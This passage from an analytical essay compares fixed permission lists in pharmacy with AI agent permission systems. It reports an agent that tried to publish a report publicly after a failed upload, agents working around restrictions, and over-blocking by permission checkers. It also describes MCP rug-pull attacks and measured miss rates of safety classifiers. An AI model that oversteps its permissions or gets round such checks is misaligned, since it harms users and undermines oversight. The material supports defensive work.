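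On balance, this looks like justified learning, with some uncertainty about rare harms. Nurses had to complete extra training, outside experts examined their work, and the government followed the advice of a safety committee that could have opposed the change. Claude Code users also widen their lists because the limits get in the way, but the user annoyed by a limit writes the new rule alone, usually in the middle of a task. The British list grew far more than most users' lists do, so growth alone is a poor sign of erosion. It matters more whether anyone examined evidence that might have led them to refuse.

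### Lists that shrink

Medical committees also remove drugs. In *Formulary Management Activities and Practice Implications*, researchers observed committees at public hospitals in a South African province. One provincial review removed 71 items and added 46, which left 366, so it cut about 18% of the original 391. Hospital committees also proposed dropping drugs that doctors had almost stopped prescribing, such as the antidepressant clomipramine.

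The provincial committee removed cimetidine, a drug that reduces stomach acid, because it cost more than the similar drug ranitidine and had many interactions. A committee that reviewed cimetidine without comparing it to similar drugs might have kept it.

Over longer periods, lists can grow or shrink. *Quantitative evaluation of essential medicines lists* counted the drugs on South Africa's national lists. The primary care list grew from 134 drugs in 1996 to 161 in 2008. The adult hospital list grew from 364 in 1998 to 390 in 2006, then fell to 357 in 2012. But the 1998 hospital list named only individual drugs, while the 2012 list also included 31 entries for whole classes of drugs. Replacing three drug names with the name of their class shortens a list but may permit more drugs, just as one rule allowing an interpreter can replace dozens of rules for single commands.

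A list can accumulate restrictions as well as drugs. At the San Diego hospital in *Formulary Reconciliation*, the formulary had 3,756 lines, and 880 of them had free-text notes. Over the years, staff had written these notes in 309 different ways. Two drugs might both be for outpatients only, but each note named its own drug, so software would treat them as separate rules. The pharmacists reduced the 309 descriptions to 155 and sorted them into six categories. They sometimes had to look up old committee minutes to find out what a restriction meant.

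### A census of tool servers

Drift is harder to observe because the list doesn't record it. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) looked for signs of it in the public registry of MCP servers, the programs that supply tools to agents. In August 2026 the registry held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Kraishan compared consecutive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. He compared the three things the registry records about a server: its description, the software packages that install it, and the web address where a remote server runs.

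| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Any change | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | 40.6% |
| New wording in the description | 36.4% |
| Package withdrawn | 9.4% |
| Move to a different host | 4.2% |

A silent change is one in which the names and identifiers stay the same but the meaning or destination changes. Every rewritten description counts, including one that corrects a spelling mistake, so a silent change can be harmless. The 370 servers (4.2%) that kept their names while their addresses moved to a different host matter more for security. The protocol doesn't notify people who had already installed them. Kraishan assumes that most of the moves were routine, but a user can't distinguish a routine move from a takeover by looking at the registry.

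Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days, so a user's review could be out of date the same day. Developers probably made many of these early changes to correct something they had just published.

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for security weaknesses. In a sample of 294 findings checked by hand, only 56% were real, and precision ranged from 17% for one type of weakness to 93% for another. The drift figures come from comparing registry records directly, so the scanner's errors don't affect them. Servers with a silent change had about three times the odds of a serious finding, but this result does depend on the scanner, and some of those findings were false alarms. Larger programs also produced more findings. If they change more often too, size could explain part of the association.

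### How often a typical server changes

The 51.1% excludes servers that had published only one version. Of all 21,643 servers, 21% changed. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, got a similar result from 120 snapshots of the same registry between April 30 and July 28, 2026. About three-quarters of the servers with enough observations never changed, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. Within 30 days, 11.9% of servers had changed their registry entry in some way, and 3.3% had changed their description.

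Bharti shows how easy it is to overestimate this. On a typical day, 1.465% of servers changed. If each change affected a random server, the share that had changed after 30 days would be:

1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30 = 35.8%

The real figure was a third of that, because the same few servers kept changing. Still, if changes are independent, a company with ten typical servers has about a 72% chance (1 − 0.881^10) that at least one entry will change within a month.

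Neither study could measure whether the tools themselves changed, which matters most. The registry has no field for a tool's definition, which includes its name, its description and the arguments it accepts, so none of the registry's 72,606 version records contains one. The server sends the definitions directly to the agent's software when the two connect. A developer can therefore add a tool that deletes files without changing anything in the registry, and a remote server's operator can do so without publishing a new version.

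The agent's software often accepts such a change without the user's approval. Errico and colleagues wrote in 2025 that almost all programs that host MCP tools automatically enabled new tools when a server added them. They also describe a real case from September 2025, in which the developer of an unofficial server for the email service Postmark changed its email-sending tool to secretly copy every message to an outside address. The server had about 1,500 downloads a week. The tool's name and apparent function stayed the same, and users who ran the latest version, as most do, began to leak their mail.

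*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists this kind of change, commonly called a "rug pull", among 38 threats to MCP systems. According to the paper, rug pulls are possible because MCP doesn't require cryptographic proof of who runs a server or what it contains. The agent's software trusts the server's address, so anyone who controls that address also controls the tool.

### When the evidence changes and the drug doesn't

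A drug on a formulary rarely changes in this way. Mibefradil, the blood-pressure drug with so many interactions, was the same substance when its manufacturer withdrew it as when it reached the market, but the evidence about it had changed. A hospital needed somebody to follow the new findings and reconsider the decision to list the drug, because insisting on the original version wouldn't have protected its patients.

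An agent's tools can go out of date when an update changes what a tool does, or when researchers discover a security flaw in a version that hasn't changed for a year. Refusing updates protects a company from a malicious update (a "rug pull"), but it also keeps the flawed version in place after the developer has released a fix.

### Removing entries

Creep is the easier of the two to control. If a user adds *r* entries a week and each expires after *T* weeks, the list stops growing when it reaches:

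|*L*| = *r* × *T*

A user who adds two entries a week would have 104 after a year if entries never expired, but 16 if each expired after eight weeks. Renewals would lengthen the list, though someone would have decided to keep those entries. Pharmacists' agreements in Washington and Florida similarly have a two-year limit. Expiry dates do little about drift, however, because a tool can change the day after someone approves it.

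A company can also remove entries that nobody has used for some time, such as 90 days. Some removals will be mistakes, since a permission like restoring a backup is rarely needed but still important, so the company should keep a record of removed entries and make them quick to restore. This works best when a person is present to notice that an action was refused. If an agent is refused at night when nobody is there, it may look for another way to do the job.

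Usage records can also make an unnecessary entry look necessary. In the tests where agents turned to more powerful tools after a temporary error, a log would have shown regular use of those tools, although the weaker ones were enough. Shi and colleagues' removal test in *Aletheia* avoids this mistake because it checks whether the agent can finish the task without the permission. The test takes more work than reading a log, so it makes sense to start with the entries that could do the most damage.

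### Fixing versions

The usual protection against drift is to approve one exact version of a tool and block any other. The software stores the version number and a fingerprint of the package's code. Errico and colleagues recommend that companies keep their own registry of approved servers with fixed versions and repeat the full security review before each update. This would have protected users of the Postmark server by keeping them on the version they first installed, unless someone approved the new one too hastily. If a server offers a new tool, the software should block it and notify an administrator.

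Kraishan proposes similar changes to the public registry. The registry would store each version's tool definitions, and the agent's software would ask for the user's consent again if a server moved to a different host. Until then, the software can record the host and fingerprint when the user first installs a server and warn the user if either changes.

Fixing a tool's version doesn't always keep its behavior the same. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, installed 16 published MCP servers at fixed versions and tested them 11 times over 11 weeks. Seven of the 59 tools changed their responses. Three did so after the researchers reinstalled the same version, perhaps because the installation fetched newer copies of other software that the tool relies on. A tool may also pass requests to an online service, which the service's operator can change at any time. Users can't fix the version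 of a server that runs entirely on somebody else's computer, because they don't install a package.

Chen and colleagues test what a tool does. When a company approves a tool, their system sends it a range of valid requests and stores the responses. Later it repeats a secret selection of these requests and blocks the tool if the new responses differ too much. In a trial with 16 tasks, the check reduced the number affected by altered tools from 15 to 9, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. Two altered tools always passed because none of the stored requests triggered the change.

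This method would probably have missed the Postmark attack, because the altered tool still sent the email and could return the usual confirmation while secretly sending a copy to someone else. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect side effects that don't appear in a response. Only a control on where the server can send data would have caught the attack.

Companies that recheck only the tools that have changed most in the past would probably miss most new changes. In Bharti's test on the registry's descriptions, rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next, and about 10% once new arrivals are included. Most servers that change have no history of changing. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its fingerprint changes and regularly reviewing everything.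 The whole registry had about 39 changed descriptions a day, so a company with a few dozen servers would rarely have more than one or two to read in a week.

### Checking combinations again

Adding an entry means rechecking the whole list, because the new entry may be dangerous in combination with older ones. Removing old entries makes this much easier. For example, cutting a list from 30 tools to 20 reduces the number of possible three-tool combinations by 72%, from 4,060 to 1,140.

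A change to a tool already on the list can complete a dangerous combination of abilities without any new entry. Suppose an office assistant can read mail, open web pages and edit a calendar that only the employee can see. The employer has left out the tool for sending messages and limited web access to fetching a few fixed addresses. An update then lets the calendar email invitations to people outside the company. The assistant could already read private mail and take in a stranger's instructions, and now it can also send data out, although the list still has the same three entries.

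A company should therefore repeat the check when a tool is updated or changes host, as well as when one is added. The reviewer can start by asking again whether the changed tool takes in outside content, reads private data or sends data out. If none of those answers has changed, the earlier check for this kind of leak still holds. If the calendar can now send data out, the reviewer has to examine only the combinations that include it.

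## When does judgment do better than a fixed list?

Even a short, up-to-date list will block some actions that would have helped. It can also lead people to choose a worse option because it is on the list. Instead, a person or a program can judge each case. Idaho's pharmacists and several coding agents now work largely this way.

### Podiatrists and the painkillers left to them

Australian podiatrists with extra training can prescribe drugs, but only from the National Podiatry Scheduled Medicines List. General podiatrists can prescribe only one opioid painkiller, codeine combined with paracetamol (acetaminophen). Podiatric surgeons can also prescribe fast-acting oxycodone. Neither group can prescribe tramadol or tapentadol, two other opioids.

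Aquilina, Kronenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Perspectives on Prescribing Restrictions and Opioid Pain Management*, interviewed 31 clinicians (ten pharmacists, nine podiatric surgeons, seven dentists and five general podiatrists) about the list. Many called codeine unreliable because the body has to convert it into an active form, and some people do this poorly. One podiatrist described a patient who got no relief from codeine after a procedure, went to an emergency department in tears and waited hours for a prescription.

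Surgeons can use oxycodone when codeine fails, but some interviewees considered it too strong for moderate pain. A pharmacist pointed out that Australia controls oxycodone more tightly than tramadol, so the list permits the drug that the law treats as riskier. A rural podiatrist said patients who needed something else might wait two months to see a doctor.

If *v*(*a*) is how much an action helps the patient, *A* the set of actions the clinician could competently take and *L* the list, the list costs the patient:

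max *v*(*a*) over *A* − max *v*(*a*) over *L*

A patient loses nothing from a fixed list of drugs if the best drug is on it, but loses a lot if the best listed drug is much worse. A reviewer who checks only whether each listed drug is safe will overlook this loss, because it depends on what the list leaves out. This comparison assumes that clinicians would otherwise choose the best drug; if they would choose a harmful one, the list protects the patient.

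Tramadol shows why that assumption matters. During the study, Australian treatment guidelines gradually dropped the drug, and researchers had raised concerns about deaths and fractures among people who took it for chronic pain. Aquilina and colleagues see this as another sign that a fixed list can't keep up with the evidence for or against a drug. That is a fair criticism of how the list works, but here the outdated list kept podiatrists from prescribing a drug that was falling out of favor.

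The interviews can't show how often patients were worse off, because the clinicians volunteered and nobody counted failed prescriptions or emergency visits. The lead researcher is a podiatrist who already considered the list too restrictive, although a colleague who is a dentist and pharmacist oversaw the analysis. One pharmacist didn't think the missing drugs were a great loss for short-term pain after surgery, and one surgeon said more choice would hardly change their practice. Still, pharmacists and dentists, whom the list doesn't restrict, made the same complaint as podiatrists.

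### Idaho replaces its list

Idaho went further than Britain did when it replaced its nurse formulary. The main account is Adams (2020), in *Pharmacist Prescriptive Authority*, which Adams wrote while working for the regulator, the Idaho State Board of Pharmacy. The state expanded what pharmacists could prescribe without a physician's agreement in several steps:

| Year | What pharmacists could prescribe |
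|---|---|
| 2011 | Vaccines for people aged 12 and over, and fluoride supplements |
| 2015–2017 | Also drugs that reverse opioid overdoses, epinephrine injectors, drugs to stop smoking and tuberculosis tests |
| 2018 | Also more than 20 categories chosen by the board |
| 2019 | Any drug for a condition that fits one of four descriptions, with some exclusions |

The four descriptions covered conditions that need no new diagnosis, are minor and usually clear up by themselves, can be identified with a simple test, or are emergencies. In 2024 the state put a more general test into law. Under the Idaho Legislature's *Practice of Pharmacy* (2024), pharmacists decide for themselves whether an act is within their profession. They must ask whether any law expressly prohibits it, whether it fits their training and experience, and whether a reasonable and prudent colleague would do it in a similar setting.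 The Idaho Board of Pharmacy's *Pharmaceutical Care Services* (2025) gives an open-ended list of services that pharmacists may offer, which now includes diagnosis.

Idaho's rule is a denylist with two tests of judgment added. *Reforming the Practice of Pharmacy* (Broughel, Haunschild and Yatsyshina, 2020), a favorable think-tank paper, describes the 2019 change as a reversal of the burden of proof. Saltzer and Schroeder objected to denylists because the people who write them overlook things. Idaho relies on pharmacists to notice what the legislature overlooked, and can punish those who don't.

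The board's reasons were mostly practical. Legislators were tired of considering a separate bill for each type of drug. Categories based on a condition, such as drugs for cold sores, don't need updating when a new drug reaches the market. The board also decided against a compulsory statewide protocol, because the board would have had to change the rules each time treatment guidelines changed. It issued template protocols instead and told pharmacists to keep them current.

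Pharmacists still had to use a protocol to assess patients, refer those they couldn't safely treat, keep records and notify the patient's primary care provider. Under the flu template, for example, a pharmacist must refer a patient whose blood oxygen is below 90%, and a pharmacy that can't measure it shouldn't prescribe for flu. The board can discipline a pharmacist who prescribes a statin without the necessary blood tests. The Idaho Legislature's *2021 Idaho Code* (2021) also barred the board from letting pharmacists prescribe controlled drugs.

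There is little evidence about outcomes. Adams reports that two years after the 2018 rules took effect, nobody had raised a safety concern with the board, and gives positive anecdotes, such as one about a tourist who was treated for a urinary infection in a town with no urgent care. But Adams also quotes a physician who asked how a pharmacist would know when a sore throat is really cancer. Complaints are a poor measure of that kind of harm, because a patient whose cancer was missed may never connect it to the pharmacist's advice.

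Pharmacists may also have written few prescriptions. According to *Through the Lens of Expanded Scope of Practice*, a 2022 review of twenty states found that pharmacists wrote at most 56 of every 10,000 contraceptive prescriptions in any state. If prescribing was similarly rare in Idaho, two years without a complaint would be weak evidence of safety.

The American Medical Association asked the governor to veto the 2019 law, objecting that pharmacists could prescribe "regardless of the severity or complexity of the patient's condition", including for cancer and bipolar disorder. The Idaho Medical Association had warned that care would become less coordinated. Broughel and colleagues reply that pharmacists face discipline and that their employers' insurers demand caution. They also point out, correctly, that doctors stand to lose business, but pharmacists can profit from selling the drugs they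 prescribe.

A general standard can also be hard to enforce. *Do pharmacy practice standards effectively describe behaviour?*, an Australian study, warns that pharmacists and regulators may interpret vague standards differently. NABP's *Report of the Committee on Law Enforcement/Legislation* (2026), from the association of US pharmacy boards, also records the worry that a board would struggle to discipline someone for a violation that nobody had specifically defined. The committee still agreed that its model law should not limit pharmacists' prescribing to specific situations.

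### A classifier in place of a long list

Developers of AI agents have begun to replace long lists with judgment. In Claude Code's auto mode, a short allowlist covers tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. The agent may also edit files inside the project, where the user can review the changes. A second language model, called a classifier, allows or blocks every other action, except those that the user's own narrow rules permit.

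The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and removes the tools' results so that instructions hidden there can't reach the classifier. A fast first stage blocks any doubtful action. A slower second stage reconsiders those actions and allows most of the harmless ones.

Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

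| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from employees' work | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the needless blocks but more than doubled the share of overeager actions that got through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

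The August 2026 comparison used different tests, so it doesn't show whether the 17% had improved. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands planted in Anthropic's study of paid testers, far more than the testers did. Those commands were clearly dangerous, but an overeager action can look like a reasonable way to do what the user asked. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

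A classifier can also catch an agent replacing a failed action with a riskier one. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt. However, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

### When the request leaves out the limits

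In a November 2026 paper, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested the automatic permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The agents worked on 128 maintenance tasks, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files, and an answer key for each task specified what the agent could change. The checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex.

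They also blocked between 10% and 37% of authorized actions. Codex's checker blocked 7% of forbidden actions and 10% of authorized ones, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart.

However, the tasks were deliberately vague. In one, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files and the checker approved. This counted as an error in the answer key because only the user's own files were in scope. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that were not in the request or in anything the tools had returned. The checkers could have blocked these actions out of caution, but they could not have known the rules. The high miss rates therefore reflect missing information at least as much as poor judgment.

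The researchers then added one sentence to each request that stated its scope. For the file task, the agent could delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a particular user and project. They gave the checkers the same actions again:

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Authorized actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% to 8% | 42% to 2% |
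| Codex | 92% to 20–26% | 10% to 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% to 20% | 29% to 2% |

The starting rates differ slightly from the original ones because a checker can give different results for the same case each time it runs. Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three rounds.

Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing sentence. Codex's checker missed 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage and the software treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, the number Claude Code needlessly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

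Once the scope was explicit, the remaining errors had other causes. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a checker can't verify the owner without seeing what the agent's tools returned earlier. In a test run on several models, adding those results cut the miss rate for job cancellations from 60% to 4%. Other errors came from Codex, which rated some actions as poorly authorized but approved them anyway because they seemed low-risk or easy to undo.

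The agents also behaved better when they repeated the tasks with the scope written down, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. But Yang and colleagues took the scope statements from the answer key, so the statements were complete and correct. A real user might forget a condition or get one wrong, which the study didn't test. It also didn't include attackers.

The added sentence is a kind of allowlist that names the permitted targets by owner, project and environment instead of naming tools. The checkers did best when they had to apply a written limit to a particular case.

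### Judging what a command actually does

A checker can know the exact scope and still not know what an action will do. The command to clean and rebuild a project may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because its effect depends on a file inside the project. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that runs a command before deciding whether to allow it:

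1. Caper saves a copy of the agent's working environment, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records changed files, attempts to connect to the network, and access to passwords or other secrets.
3. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's task.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

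In one test, a command to update a database also deleted three of its tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB, so the model blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the update.

The researchers compared Caper with six existing systems on two benchmarks. On 682 tasks with various dangers, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper and in 14.8–21.2% with the others. The second benchmark had 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool with hidden harmful code. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these with Caper and in at least 35.3% with the others. Each dangerous task had a safe twin with the same request and command, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the twins.

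Results on those twins show that observing a command's effects in an actual run helped the checker recognize safe commands, while predicting the effects did not. Without a report of effects, the same model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, and harm still occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks. When a model predicted the effects instead, harm fell to 3.9%, but the checker still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

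Caper's sandbox adds about half a second to each allowed command, and the model typically takes another three seconds to decide. Its main limitation is that it can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox, such as an email or a payment, so it has to block these during the trial run. It also covers only shell commands. A malicious program might detect the trial and do nothing harmful until later, and neither benchmark included an attacker who adapted to Caper.

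### Where each approach errs

An error in a fixed list recurs every time the list is used. If the list wrongly leaves out a drug, every patient who needs that drug is affected, but adding it once fixes the problem for all of them. A classifier's errors are scattered and can change from one run to the next, so a developer has to keep sampling its decisions to find them.

How harmful an action could be also affects the choice. Let *q* be the share of proposed actions of some type that are dangerous, *H* the harm one does, and *B* the benefit of a good one. If a checker misses a share *m* of dangerous actions and blocks a share *f* of good ones, the average cost per action is:

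- allow them all: *qH*
- block them all: (1 − *q*)*B*
- check each one: *qmH* + (1 − *q*)*fB*

Checking is the cheapest option only when *H*/*B* lies between two limits:

(1 − *q*)*f* / (*q*(1 − *m*)) < *H*/*B* < (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) / (*qm*)

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. The error rates above then give these limits:

| Checker | Allow without checking if *H*/*B* is below | Block outright if *H*/*B* is above |
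|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March results | 5 | 5,900 |
| Codex, vague requests | Checking is never the cheapest | Checking is never the cheapest |
| Codex, written scope, worse of two runs | 41 | 3,700 |

The figures are illustrative, since nobody knows *q* and the error rates come from different tests. They also leave out the cost of the check. But they help explain why auto mode has three levels. It allows file edits within the project because they are easy to reverse, which keeps *H* small. It sends most other actions to the classifier. Anthropic designed it never to approve sending secrets to an outside destination, because the harm may be severe and nobody can take the secrets back, although a classifier can still miss such an attempt.

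Attackers make outright blocking more attractive. If one proposed action in ten were dangerous, the upper limit for auto mode would fall from 5,900 to about 53. An agent that reads strangers' messages therefore needs more actions blocked outright than one that works only on its user's files.

The vague Codex requests show why it matters whether someone can specify the case in advance. Using that checker was not justified at any level of harm until the user's limits were written down. A hospital should block errors that are severe, irreversible and simple to define in a rule, such as injecting vincristine near the spine. A pharmacist's judgment is better for treating a cold sore, because the options change, a mistake is usually minor and the patient can come back.

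The hardest actions to control are severe, irreversible and difficult to specify, such as a first large payment to a new supplier. A list would have to either block every such payment or allow fraudulent ones. A classifier that misses one dangerous action in six is too unreliable, and a quick approval prompt is little better. For these payments, someone should call the supplier on a number that didn't come from the invoice.
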